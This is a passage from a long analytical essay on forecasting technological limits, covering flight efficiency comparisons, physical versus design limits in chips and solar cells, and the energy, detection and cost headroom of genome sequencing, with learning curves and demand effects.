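| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |

A monarch butterfly beats a Boeing 747 by eight orders of magnitude on distance flown per unit of energy. *Flights of wonder*, a blog post announcing the results, estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, and concludes that "Evolution mostly won." But a monarch weighs about half a gram and a 747 weighs hundreds of tonnes. Because they do such different tasks, nobody could use the butterfly's score to forecast the fuel consumption of airliners. Counting weight removes most of the gap, and AI Impacts notes that the scores then span less than two orders of magnitude.

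On that better measure, the albatross averages 2.2, still 3.6 times the 747's 0.61. But AI Impacts states that it left out the energy albatrosses gain from the wind as they soar for long stretches, so the gap doesn't prove that airliners have almost two doublings left. A short calculation suggests that this omission matters. In steady level flight, the score multiplied by the strength of gravity (9.8) equals the wing's lift-to-drag ratio times the share of fuel energy that ends up as thrust. For the 747 the result is 6, which is about right for a ratio of 17 and an engine that turns a third of its fuel's energy into thrust. For the albatross it is about 22. Muscles turn only about a quarter of their energy supply into work, so without the wind the bird would need a lift-to-drag ratio of nearly 90, while the best gliders reach about 70.

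The same omission later reversed the conclusion. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, with a score of 111.7, and concluded that engineers beat evolution on this measure by two orders of magnitude. That score would require a lift-to-drag ratio above 1,000. It leaves out the solar energy that powers the drone, so it is worthless as a measure of flight efficiency. Once the free energy is set aside, the comparison gives no good reason to think that the albatross flies more efficiently than a modern airliner.

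Animals and machines also face different constraints. An albatross has to grow from an egg, catch its food and repair its own wings, but it can wait for a favourable wind. An airliner has to carry people at about 900 km/h on a timetable. AI Impacts points out that none of its examples was optimised purely for these measures, and treats the results as weak evidence about what is achievable. A machine's ceiling may be well above the animal's score if the animal had extra burdens, or below it if the machine has them.

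Evolution also favours whatever leaves more offspring, so fuel economy matters only as far as it helps with that. A natural example is therefore rarely at the ceiling, and the lack of one is hardly evidence that something is impossible. No animal flies faster than sound, but aircraft have done so since 1947. An existence proof is a reliable lower bound only if the example does the same task and we count everything it consumes. Even then, it doesn't show what a machine of equal performance would cost or how long it would take to develop.

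### Telling a physical limit from a design limit

Formulas for physical limits and design limits look much alike. An analyst can tell them apart by listing the assumptions in the derivation and checking whether a different device could violate any of them and still do the task. The limit is physical only if no device could. Markov gives the same advice to engineers trying to get past a limit, writing that "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it."

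Markov's own example comes from chip manufacturing, where light projects the circuit pattern onto silicon. Under the Abbe diffraction limit, a lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength. The industry's lasers have a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so with the best lenses the smallest spot is 193/2.8, or about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used these lasers for the chip generations labelled 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres. They lit the pattern from asymmetric angles and distorted it in advance so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. Diffraction still set the size of the spot, but it was wrong to assume that a factory couldn't make features smaller than that spot.

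For solar cells, each broken assumption leads to a higher limit:

| Device | Highest possible efficiency | What holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon cell | 29.4% | Auger recombination in silicon |
| Any cell with one band gap | 33.7% | One gap for photons of all energies |
| Perovskite-silicon tandem | 43% | Only two gaps |
| Any device powered by sunlight | 95% | Temperatures of the sun and the device |

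The last row uses Carnot's formula with the sun's surface at 5,800 K and the device at 300 K. No choice of materials or layers can exceed this limit, and more careful calculations give somewhat lower values. The ceiling for turning sunlight into electricity therefore lies between 35.5 percent, which the tandem record shows is possible, and 95 percent. That leaves less than one and a half doublings of efficiency above the record, so any larger improvement in solar power has to come from its price.

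The test can also reveal assumptions that look favourable but aren't. An idealised model gives a true upper bound only if each idealisation raises the result, and perfect absorption doesn't always do so. Bercx, Saniz and colleagues (2017) found in *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework* that a solar cell that absorbs every usable photon can be less efficient than one that lets some through. Because absorption and emission go together, a perfect absorber also loses the most energy by emitting light. A thinner layer absorbs less sunlight but also emits less, and with a narrow band gap this can raise the efficiency above the Shockley-Queisser limit for that gap.

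Theorists have also proposed designs that break assumptions no working device has broken yet. In *Photonically-confined solar cells*, Friend and Di (2021) calculate that a silicon cell that trapped the light it emits could have an efficiency limit of 49 percent instead of 32.7 percent. They expect the trapping to suppress the other losses too, which is the harder part for silicon. This kind of calculation is a reason to stop treating the single-junction limit as a physical limit, so it can raise the upper end of a bracket, but raising the lower end would take a working cell.

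A forecaster can also tighten a loose limit by adding physical constraints that apply to every device. Markov's best example is a result by the computer scientist David Fisher on parallel computing. Processors take up space, and signals between them can't travel faster than light. Without those two constraints, a long calculation split among enough processors might finish almost at once. With them, a calculation that takes T steps on a single processor takes at least about the cube root of T steps on a flat chip, and the fourth root in three dimensions, however many processors share the work. For 10^12 steps, the minimum is around 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, apart from constant factors. This limit is much tighter than those based on energy alone, and no new kind of transistor would remove it.

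The list of assumptions can only include known limits. Markov suggests that persistent engineering trouble may be a sign of an unknown limit, and wondered in 2014 whether one was making reliable quantum computers so hard to scale up. Such trouble is weak evidence, since most hard engineering problems have ordinary causes. Still, an upper bound from known physics may be too high because of a limit nobody has discovered, a weakness that a working example doesn't have.

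## How far genome sequencing is from its physical limits

Reading a human genome at 30x coverage means identifying a base about 93 billion times, assuming the genome is 3.1 billion bases long (the usual range is 3.0 to 3.2 billion). Physical laws set a minimum for the energy and material this takes, and each sequencing method adds tighter limits.

### The energy of a genome-sized record

A base is one of four letters, so recording it takes 2 bits, and recording the whole genome takes 6.2 billion. Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Multiplying the two gives

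6.2 × 10^9 bits × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 1.8 × 10^-11 joules

At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, this energy costs about 5 × 10^-19 dollars, which is 20 orders of magnitude below the $60 that Ultima advertises for its reagents. The exact number of bits hardly affects this gap, because erasing all thirty readings of each base, instead of one finished sequence, would raise the minimum by only one and a half orders of magnitude.

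Landauer's limit doesn't imply that the price can fall by another factor of 10^20, partly because the limit applies to erasing a record, not reading DNA. In principle, a device can make a measurement and write the result into blank memory without having to release any minimum amount of heat. The minimum applies when somebody clears the memory to reuse it. If a laboratory kept all its records, the limit would set no minimum on the heat it released, however many genomes it read.

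Energy is also a tiny part of the cost of sequencing. Roche launched the AXELIOS 1, a nanopore machine, in June 2026. Its specification sheet, *AXELIOS 1 Platform for Next-Generation Sequencing* (Roche, 2026), lists two electrical supplies of up to 240 volts and 30 amps each for the sequencing instrument, which reads about 16 genomes in a 5.5-hour run. At full draw, the instrument would use 14.4 kilowatts, or 79 kilowatt-hours per run. That is 5 kilowatt-hours (1.8 × 10^7 joules) per genome, which costs 50 cents. A smaller instrument that prepares the molecules adds at most 5 cents. The real consumption must be lower, since a machine normally draws less than its rated supply. Landauer's limit is up to 18 orders of magnitude below this figure, and reaching it would save a laboratory about 50 cents per genome.

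### What living cells prove

A human cell copies its genome before it divides, so it is the obvious comparison for a sequencing machine. Copying starts at many points along each chromosome. At each point the double strand opens and two forks move apart, while polymerases build new strands behind them. *A chromatin structure‐based model accurately predicts DNA replication timing in human cells* uses a fork speed of about 50 bases per second and finds that one active fork for every 1.3 million bases fits the measurements best. At that speed, a fork needs 7.2 hours to cover 1.3 million bases. Copying the genome takes 8.3 hours in the full simulation and 6 to 10 hours in real cells.

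Fifty bases per second is a high estimate of fork speed. *3D replicon distributions arise from stochastic initiation and domino-like DNA replication progression* uses 28 bases per second for most of the copying period, and *Measuring S-Phase Duration from Asynchronous Cells* gives 1,000 to 2,000 bases per minute, or 17 to 33 per second. If forks are that slow, cells need more of them to finish copying on time. Polymerases can work much faster in other organisms, such as the gut bacterium *E. coli*, where forks move at up to about 1,000 bases per second.

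A single polymerase working at the human rate of 50 bases per second would take 59 years to copy 93 billion bases. At the bacterial rate, it would take three years. Cells and sequencing machines both avoid this delay by processing many stretches of DNA in parallel.

Sequencing machines can already read DNA faster than a human cell copies it. A cell holds two sets of chromosomes and copies both strands of each, a total of 12.4 billion bases in about 8.3 hours, or about 415,000 per second. *Roche Xpounds on New Sequencing Technology* (2025), a post on the genomics blog Omics! Omics!, puts Roche's sensor at about 500 million bases per second, 1,200 times the cell's rate. In a record attempt described in Roche's *AXELIOS 1 is here*, the company and two partners sequenced a complete human genome in under four hours. But Roche's instrument is far larger than a cell. It weighs 438 kilograms, while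 a cell copies its DNA in a nucleus about a hundredth of a millimetre across.

Cells still use far less energy per base than sequencers. A polymerase gets its energy from the nucleotide it is attaching, which carries three phosphate groups. Two of them come off together as the nucleotide joins the strand, and the cell then splits that pair. Under the conditions inside a cell, the two steps release roughly 100 kilojoules per mole, or 1.7 × 10^-19 joules per base. For 93 billion bases the total is 1.5 × 10^-8 joules, about 15 orders of magnitude below the upper bound for the AXELIOS 1 and about 28 times Landauer's limit for the same number of bits at body temperature. This total covers only the copying reaction. Making the nucleotides from simpler molecules takes tens of times more energy, and each replication fork also needs dozens of other proteins.

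The cost of the material is equally negligible. A nucleotide in a DNA strand weighs about 5.4 × 10^-22 grams, so 93 billion of them weigh 50 picograms. At a million dollars per gram, they would cost a two-hundredth of a cent. Laboratories start with far more DNA than this. The standard method in *Redefining nanopore sequencing with Duplex Sequencing by Expansion (SBX-D)*, by Chandrasekar, Nabavi and colleagues, uses 50 nanograms, or about 15,000 copies of the genome, although thirty copies would be enough if none were wasted.

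DNA copying in cells shows that a molecular machine can tell the four bases apart dozens of times a second, accurately and with very little energy. After proofreading and repair, a human cell makes only about one error per billion bases. But copying produces another DNA molecule, which is no easier for us to read than the original. Sequencing has to turn a difference of a few atoms into a signal strong enough for a computer to store, which cells never do. The cell therefore shows that the chemistry of sequencing by synthesis, which also builds a matching strand, can work this well, but it doesn't show that the detection can. It is even weaker evidence about nanopores that read the original strand, which don't have to copy anything.

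### Photons, dyes and cameras

The tighter limits begin with detection. In optical sequencing, the signal comes from dye molecules, and a group of researchers with NHGRI technology grants analysed the difficulties of this approach in 2009. A dye molecule absorbs a photon, stays excited for a few billionths of a second and emits another photon. Under a bright enough laser, it can do this millions of times per second, so a camera can detect a single molecule within a few milliseconds. While excited, however, the dye can go dark for a while (blinking) or break down permanently (bleaching), and a stronger laser makes it bleach sooner.

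Photons also arrive at random. If a detector receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, so a signal of 100 photons has 10 percent noise and one of 10,000 has 1 percent. Reading faster leaves fewer photons per base, which makes mistakes more likely.

The 2009 group used information theory to estimate how fast a machine could read DNA under these conditions. Its example was a design that monitors single polymerases as they work, with 100 milliwatts of laser power divided among four colours.

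| Camera exposure | Bases per second at each site | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | about 30 | below 0.28% |
| 50 milliseconds | 20 | more than five orders of magnitude lower |

Giving up a third of the speed cuts the errors so sharply because a mistake happens only when the background is unusually bright or the signal unusually dim. As the exposure gets longer, such extremes become rare much faster than the noise shrinks. Halving the laser power roughly halved the speed and still raised the error rate more than 10,000-fold. The group didn't publish the underlying calculation, so 30 bases per second is best treated as a rough design limit. That is close to the speed of a human replication fork. The group thought that 50 bases per second would need another kind of detection.

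At 30 bases per second, a million sites could read a 30x genome in 52 minutes. The camera then has to keep up. In 2009 the preferred cameras for single molecules read 35 million pixels per second. Molecules scattered at random on a surface used up about 100 pixels each, because the camera also had to photograph the gaps between them. A member of the group had brought this down to four pixels by arranging the DNA in a regular pattern, and the group hoped eventually to reach one. A fast scientific camera of the 2020s reads a 10-megapixel image about 500 times per second, or 5 billion pixels. Dividing 93 billion readings by these rates gives the camera time for one genome:

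| Pixels per base reading | 2009 camera | Current camera |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 days | 31 minutes |
| 4 | 3 hours | 74 seconds |
| 1 | 44 minutes | 19 seconds |

These times assume one image per base, so a machine that photographs each of the four colours separately needs four times as long. One pixel per molecule is also an ideal case, and *A theoretical analysis of single molecule protein sequencing via weak binding spectra* treats it that way for a similar method of reading proteins. When molecules land in wells at random, at most 37 percent of the wells get exactly one.

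The fastest optical machine in LatchBio's *A Primer on NGS Technologies and Their Specs (2025)*, the DNBSEQ-T20×2 from the Chinese company MGI, produces 72 trillion bases in 80 hours, which is 250 million per second, or a little over six minutes per genome. A single current camera working at one pixel per base would be 20 times faster. Manufacturers could also add more cameras, so the camera limits a machine's cost more than its speed.

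Diffraction, which chip makers also face, is harder to avoid. Spots glowing in red light of 600 nanometres blur together unless they are about 0.3 micrometres apart, so each needs about 0.09 square micrometres. A genome needs about 310 million fragments if the machine reads 300 bases from each, and these would fit on 28 square millimetres, less than the area of a fingernail. Ultima's wafers are about 200 millimetres across, and the newer ones hold some 20 billion reads, or one per 1.6 square micrometres or so. The wafer could therefore hold about 17 times as many spots before reaching the diffraction limit. Other makers may already pack their spots more tightly.

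Diffraction is only a design limit. Some microscopes already get past it by making neighbouring dyes light up at different moments, so that software can locate each one separately. This takes more images, so a sequencing machine would need more time to get the extra resolution.

Machines that read clusters are also limited because all the strands in a cluster have to grow in step, and in each cycle a few fail to add their base and fall behind. If 99 percent succeed each time, only 22 percent are still in step after 150 cycles; at 99.9 percent, 86 percent are. The strands that have fallen behind show the wrong colour and eventually obscure the correct signal, which is why these machines read short fragments. Better chemistry makes the reads longer, but any success rate below 100 percent still limits their length. Machines that read single molecules have no strands to keep in step, so this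 limit also comes from the design.

### Reading DNA through a pore

Nanopores need no light. *Movi*, a paper on software for matching DNA reads, gives the speed of Oxford Nanopore's instruments as 420 bases per second per pore. It also reports that the company's largest flow cell, as of October 2023, had 2,675 channels, each reading one pore at a time. If every channel worked all the time, the flow cell could read 1.1 million bases per second and would need 23 hours for a 30x genome. Oxford Nanopore's largest instrument holds 48 flow cells.

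The speed per pore is already 14 times the 2009 estimate for an optical site. Noise sets the limit here as well, because the current consists of individual ions. A typical current of 100 picoamperes carries about 620 million ions per second, and their number varies at random just as the number of photons does. Suppose that neighbouring signal levels differ by 5 percent of the current, and that software should confuse them about once in a hundred readings. The levels then have to be about five standard deviations apart, so the noise can be at most 1 percent:

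1/√N = 0.01, so N = 10,000 ions

10,000 ions ÷ 620 million ions per second ≈ 16 microseconds per base

This allows about 62,000 bases per second, some 150 times the current speed. The estimate is generous because amplifiers add their own noise, particularly at high speed. Doubling the assumed difference between levels would quadruple the estimated speed. Without anything to slow it, DNA passes through a pore at around a million bases per second, which is too fast to read, so Oxford Nanopore uses an enzyme to slow it down.

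Overlapping signals make native DNA much harder to read than this calculation assumes. The pore is longer than a single base, and LatchBio reports that the current typically depends on five or six bases at once. With four possible bases at each position, software has to tell apart 4^5 = 1,024 or 4^6 = 4,096 combinations instead of four, and many of them produce nearly the same current. The chemical modifications that cells attach to some bases add more combinations.

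Roche's method, sequencing by expansion, removes the overlap by reading a substitute for the DNA. In the process Chandrasekar and colleagues describe, a heavily modified polymerase builds a matching strand from artificial nucleotides, each carrying a long folded loop. Acid then cuts the strand's original backbone at every nucleotide, and the loops unfold into a new molecule, the Xpandomer. *Sequencing by Expansion (SBX)* reports that the Xpandomer is more than 50 times longer than the DNA it represents. Each base now has its own stretch of the molecule with a distinctive effect on the current, and a built-in stop holds that stretch in the pore for measurement. A short voltage pulse then moves the molecule to the next stop.

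The artificial nucleotides weigh about 20 kilodaltons each, some 60 times as much as ordinary ones, but 93 billion of them would weigh only 3 nanograms. The larger drawback is that the method has to copy the DNA first, which reintroduces copying errors and loses information about chemical modifications.

Omics! Omics! gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.0 milliseconds between pulses, or 500 to 670 bases per second per pore. The sensor has more than 8 million wells, according to Roche's *Be 1 step ahead with AXELIOS 1*, and often over 90 percent of them produce useful data. Ninety percent of 8 million is 7.2 million pores, which would deliver 3.6 to 4.8 billion bases per second if they read without interruption. The actual rate of 500 million is a seventh to a tenth of that, or about 70 bases per second for the average pore.

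The figures in Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) suggest where the rest of the output is lost. A four-hour run yields 40 billion reads if the fragments are about 175 bases long, but only 10 billion if they average 500. The output is therefore 490 million bases per second for the short fragments and 350 million for the longer ones. If the pores lost most of their time waiting for the next molecule, longer fragments should have increased the output. Blocked pores, or long Xpandomers that the polymerase failed to finish, would fit the numbers better. The output also seems to fall during a run. Chandrasekar and colleagues sequenced seven genomes in one hour, but Roche specifies only about 16 in four hours. Pores that stop working could explain the difference, but Roche's specification may also be conservative.

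Faster pulses would also add measurement errors. A single pass over a strand already gets about one base in a hundred wrong. About half of these errors come from measuring the Xpandomer, and the rest come from building it, which faster pulses wouldn't affect. For whole genomes, Roche therefore links the two strands of each fragment and reads both. If the two strands' errors were independent, both readings would give the same wrong base about once in 30,000 bases, or Q45 on the Phred scale. Roche specifies about Q38, nearly five times as many errors, so some errors probably affect both strands.

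Nearly all these figures come from Roche or its partners. *Deciphering transcriptome complexity via long‐read sequencing* also complains that manufacturers supply many of the performance figures for new long-read machines. A twofold error in such figures would make little difference to headroom measured in orders of magnitude, though it would matter to a buyer.

### The headroom under each limit

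The headroom values below are rounded calculations from the figures above, not published estimates. The rows for optical machines and nanopores describe the output of a machine or pore, not its price.

| Limit | Today | At the limit | Headroom in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for Landauer's limit, against the price of reagents | $60 | $5 × 10^-19 | 20 |
| Landauer's limit, against the energy a machine uses | up to 1.8 × 10^7 joules | 1.8 × 10^-11 joules | up to 18 |
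| Chemical energy of copying 93 billion bases | up to 1.8 × 10^7 joules | 1.5 × 10^-8 joules | up to 15 |
| Ion noise in a pore reading native DNA | 420 bases per second | 62,000 bases per second | 2.2 |
| Ion noise in all the pores of Roche's sensor | 500 million bases per second | 450 billion bases per second | 3 |
| Roche's sensor at its present pulse rate, with no idle pores | 500 million bases per second | 3.6 to 4.8 billion bases per second | 0.9 to 1 |
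| One camera at one pixel per base | 250 million bases per second | 5 billion bases per second | 1.3 |
| Diffraction on Ultima's wafer | 1.6 square micrometres per read | 0.09 square micrometres per read | 1.2 |

Genome sequencing is very far from its physical limits but much closer to the limits of particular designs. The energy bounds leave room for at least twelve orders of magnitude of improvement, even if the AXELIOS 1 uses only a hundredth of the power its supplies could deliver. The designs have one to three orders of magnitude left, or roughly three to ten doublings of output, and their makers can extend that by adding pores or cameras, or by finding another way to read DNA.

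Neither kind of headroom translates directly into a lower price. Roche's sensor reads twice as many bases per second as the fastest optical machine in LatchBio's comparison, yet Omics! Omics! reports its list price as $150 per genome, two and a half times what Ultima advertises. Part of the difference pays for reading both strands.

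## From a physical limit to an attainable price

The price of a product is the sum of what its components cost, and a breakthrough in one component does nothing for the others. Suppose one component accounts for a share s of the total. Removing it entirely leaves 1 − s of the original cost, so the total improves by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Eliminating a component that makes up half the cost can at best halve the price, and a tenfold reduction requires eliminating one that makes up at least 90 percent. If a component that accounts for a fraction s of the cost becomes k times cheaper, the price falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − s + s/k). In computing, the same formula is known as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can speed up when one part runs faster.

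### Coal power and the price of fuel

Coal-fired electricity has an unusually long cost record. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs its inflation-adjusted generating cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 as the sum of fuel, capital, and operation and maintenance costs. Between 1902 and 1970 the total fell by 90 percent, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3. Better thermal efficiency (the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity) produced 55 percent of the fall. Another 26 percent came from using the plants' capacity more fully, and most of the rest came from cheaper construction and maintenance.

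The earliest plants had efficiencies below 3 percent. By the 1960s the average had reached 32 to 34 percent, where it stayed. The steam cycle of a typical modern plant is limited to an efficiency of about 46 percent, and losses in the boiler, turbine and pumps reduce that by almost a third. McNerney and colleagues calculate that raising efficiency from 33 to 43 percent would cut the fuel cost by only 23 percent.

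The price of coal shows no trend over 130 years. Economists expect roughly this of a traded commodity, because if a fall in price were predictable, traders would bet on it and the price would fall sooner. Once efficiency stopped rising, the fuel cost followed the coal price, which therefore sets a floor under the cost of coal power. That floor can move a lot, and between 1968 and 1978 higher coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64 percent.

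The cost of coal power hasn't fallen to that floor. Construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because of pollution controls, and the total cost in 2006 was 57 percent above its 1970 level. Fuel and capital had contributed about equally since 1984, so fuel's dominance is a projection that assumes plants become cheaper to build again. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) puts fuel at about 40 percent of the total and calls this a "hard bound" on future declines, provided coal stays at its present price. If everything except fuel became free, the cost would fall by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5.

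Reaching the physical limit would help even less. An ideal engine running on 600°C steam would reach the Carnot limit of 66 percent efficiency and burn half as much coal as an average plant, but the total cost would fall by only a fifth. The floor also applies to only one design, since wind and solar plants burn no fuel.

### The price of a genome, step by step

Advertised genome prices usually leave out the cost of most steps. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) explains that the "$1,000 genome" of 2014 covered only reagents, and that NHGRI's broader measure didn't fall below $1,000 until 2019. Ultima's $60 also covers only reagents, so the costs of the other steps have to come from other sources. The figures below are from several countries and different kinds of test, so their total is a rough guide.

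*Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine* estimates that ordering a Norwegian cancer test and taking the sample costs $179, nearly all of it for staff time and overheads. The $10 used here for extracting DNA from the sample is an assumption, because published breakdowns rarely list that step separately. A technician then prepares the library by cutting the DNA into fragments and attaching short known sequences that let the machine hold and identify them. The University of Calgary charges $105 for a whole-genome library, presumably in Canadian dollars, or about US$75.

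That price is close to one from Germany. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) costed every step of a test that sequences a patient's tumour DNA at 100x, their healthy DNA at 30x, and the tumour's RNA. Library materials for the two genomes cost €112 to €122. A biologist's time for interpreting the results and writing the report cost €61, or about $70. The time of the technician who runs the samples costs $6 to $10 per sample, according to *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*.

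*Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology* finds that published cost studies often leave out computing and storage or hide them in overheads. GW Genomics, a university laboratory, charges $0.08 per processor-hour and $250 per terabyte per year, according to its price list, *Pricing and Services*. At those rates, a standard analysis taking some 200 processor-hours costs $16. Storing a well-compressed genome of about 20 gigabytes costs $5 a year. A laboratory that keeps 100 gigabytes of less compressed data pays $25 a year, and after two and a half years it has spent more on storing the genome than on the reagents for reading it.

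| Component | Cost | What mainly keeps it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the test and taking the sample | $179 | Staff time |
| DNA extraction | $10 | Kit prices, staff time |
| Library preparation | $75 | Kit prices, staff time |
| Reagents for reading | $60 | Density of the spots, supplier's margin |
| Sequencing machine | $4 | How fully the laboratory uses it |
| Technician | $10 | Wages |
| Computing | $16 | Price of processors |
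| Storage for ten years | $50 | Price of disks, amount of data kept |
| Interpretation and report | $70 | Skilled wages |
| Total | $474 | |

Reagents make up 13 percent of the total, so making them free would lower the price by a factor of only 1.15, about a fifth of a halving. When reagents cost $5,000, making them free would have cut the total thirteenfold, assuming the other steps cost what they do now. Free reagents would still make a larger difference for research genomes. If the sample is already in a freezer, nobody needs a medical report and the laboratory stores the data for one year, the total is $180. Reagents are a third of that, so making them free would lower the price by a factor of 1.5.

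Laboratories mostly pay much more than these totals. NGI Sweden's *price examples* lists about 6,000 kronor, or roughly $600, for a 30x human genome, including library preparation and standard analysis. That price is for sequencing on an Illumina machine, at a rate that industry users don't get. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that had costed the whole testing process and found costs of £2,114 to £4,423 per human genome, mostly with older machines.

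Much of the difference comes from patient volume and spare capacity, as the German study shows. Its cost per patient was €3,432 with 2,000 patients a year and staff charged only for the minutes they worked. The cost rose to €7,611 with 300 patients a year and allowances for whole staff positions, holidays and backup equipment. Staff costs alone ranged from €310 to €1,571 per patient. The table above assumes conditions like those in the cheaper case, with busy machines and no idle staff.

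Reading also remains the largest single expense in that laboratory. The flow cell, the chamber in which the machine reads the DNA, cost €2,060 per patient. That is 60 percent of the lowest total and 27 percent of the highest, so free flow cells would cut the lowest total by a factor of 2.5 and the highest by 1.4. The flow cell cost is so high partly because the test needs 130x coverage in all, and partly because only 44 percent of the bases read from preserved tumour tissue add to the coverage. By the study's formula, the same flow cell could read 79 genomes at 30x if every base counted, at a flow-cell cost of about €210 each. With the wasted bases, the equivalent is €475, so the price of a genome depends on the state of the sample as well as on the machine.

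### What the $60 pays for

The machine is a small part of the cost of reading a genome. Ultima Genomics' larger model costs about $4 per genome if used at full capacity for five years ($1.25 million divided by 300,000 genomes), on top of the $60 for reagents. The company also sells an optional $125,000 sample-preparation robot, which adds 42 cents per genome.

Competitors' accounts give a rough idea of what Ultima's reagents cost to make. Illumina (2026) reported revenue of $4.34 billion for 2025. It spent about 32 percent of that on making and delivering its products, 22 percent on research and development, and 23 percent on selling and administration, which left 23 percent as operating profit. If Ultima's $60 divided the same way, the reagents would cost $19 to make. PacBio (2026), a smaller maker of long-read machines, spent 64 percent of its third-quarter revenue on production, which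 would put the figure at $38. Both companies also sell machines and services, so neither percentage is exact for reagents.

Competition could remove some of this margin. Without its operating profit, Illumina could cut prices by a factor of 1.3. Charging only what its products cost to make would lower prices about threefold, but would leave no money to develop the next machine. Competition hasn't had much effect on the margin so far. For the third quarter of 2026, Illumina (2026) reported that it kept 69.4 percent of revenue after production costs, excluding tariff refunds, slightly more than in 2025.

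Physics sets almost no minimum cost for the materials, but diffraction limits how densely an optical machine can pack its spots. Ultima's wafer could hold roughly 17 times as many spots before reaching that limit. Reagents have to cover the surface however many spots it holds, so packing in more spots would use less reagent per genome.

But buyers receive only part of such a gain. Ultima's new wafer produces 20 billion reads, enough for 60 genomes at about 333 million reads each. At $60 per genome, the wafer brings in $3,600. *Sequencing Costs* lists the earlier wafer, which produces 12 billion reads, at $2,880, or about $80 per genome. Output per wafer rose by two thirds, but the price per genome fell by only a quarter. Either the new wafer costs more to make or Ultima is keeping some of the saving.

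The remaining steps depend on wages, the price of computing and the rules for medical tests. These steps are all far from any physical limit, but a better sequencing machine wouldn't make them cheaper.

### Learning curves with a floor

Forecasters often plot a product's cost against the total number of units ever made, which they call a learning curve or experience curve. The data frequently follow a power law, known as Wright's law, in which each doubling of total production lowers the cost by the same percentage. Adding a floor gives

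c = c_min + a x^(−b)

where c is the cost per unit, x is total production so far and c_min is the floor. The constant a is the part of the cost above the floor when x = 1, and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of production multiplies the part above the floor by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, that part falls by 20 percent per doubling.

Take a product that costs $100 today, $20 of which is a material that will never get cheaper. A forecaster who applies the 20 percent to the whole price soon goes wrong:

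| Doublings of total production | Forecast without a floor | Forecast with a $20 floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $84 |
| 5 | $33 | $46 |
| 10 | $11 | $29 |
| 20 | $1 | $21 |

The opposite mistake is to treat today's materials bill as the floor. McNerney and colleagues find that the fuel cost of coal power fell by 14 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1902 and 1970, so it must have been at least 14 cents in 1902. A floor set at that level would have been more than four times the entire cost of coal power in 1970. The fuel cost fell because plants needed far less coal per kilowatt-hour, while the price per tonne stayed about the same. A safer floor is based on the price of each material multiplied by the smallest quantity that any known process could use.

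The formula also assumes that the product stays the same. The price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law until production ended in the late 1920s, and then Ford moved on to better, more expensive cars. Pollution controls similarly changed coal plants. A hospital that moves from 30x to 100x coverage for tumours is also buying a different product, so its bill can rise even as the cost per base falls.

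Each component of a genome's cost needs its own curve and floor. Suppose denser spots cut reagent costs tenfold, robots and smaller volumes cut library preparation costs fivefold, and the other laboratory and computing costs halve. These are guesses, though the library figure has some support. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* cites a hospital programme for bacterial genomes that already spends an average of $65 on reagents for preparation and reading together, helped by smaller reaction volumes. Under these assumptions, the research genome would cost about $45, two halvings below today's $180. The clinical genome would still cost about $315, because ordering, sampling and interpretation would make up $249 of it.

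Even those costs aren't fixed. A patient can post a tube of saliva instead of visiting a clinic, and Altbürger and colleagues expect AI to speed up the interpretation of results. The estimate of about $45 for research is therefore a practical performance ceiling for known methods with modest changes, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. That whole range is still many orders of magnitude above the energy cost at Landauer's limit.

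### When nobody pays for more

Progress can also stop because buyers don't want more data. A supplier that halves its price has to sell more than twice as much to increase its revenue. If customers are content with the amount of data they already buy, a cheaper machine would bring in less revenue than the old one, so the supplier has little reason to develop it.

This problem is worse because reading the DNA is only a small part of what a clinical genome costs. Halving the price of reading lowers the $474 total by only 6 percent, and few hospitals would order many more tests for a saving of that size.

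Some sales figures suggest that demand is already limited. PacBio introduced a chemistry that lowers the price of its sequencing, and by the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for more than half of the consumables revenue from the company's main machine, the Revio. Total consumables revenue fell from $21.3 million a year earlier to $20.8 million, and annual consumables revenue per Revio fell from about $236,000 to $204,000. Customers seem not to have bought enough extra data to offset the lower price, although one quarter during a product change is weak evidence. Complete Genomics also concedes that the largest machines, including one of its own, have had fewer buyers than the class below.

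Many customers don't use the cheapest option available. According to MarketBeat's *Illumina Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Illumina's newest large machine, the NovaSeq X, handled 83 percent of its customers' sequencing volume but brought in only 59 percent of the revenue. Customers on other machines were therefore paying about 3.4 times as much per unit of data. Illumina still placed more than ten older NovaSeq 6000 machines that quarter, and some customers plan to keep that model for years. Hospitals have to revalidate a test when they change machines, which probably explains part of this.

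The same results contain the best evidence against a general limit. Illumina's revenue from sequencing consumables grew by 5 percent in a year while customers were moving to the cheaper machine, so the volume they bought must have grown faster than the average price fell. The growth came from medicine, with clinical consumables revenue rising by 15 percent outside China while research and applied revenue fell by 7 percent. MarketBeat reports that management blamed the weakness in research on uncertain funding, which limits budgets more than what scientists would like to sequence.

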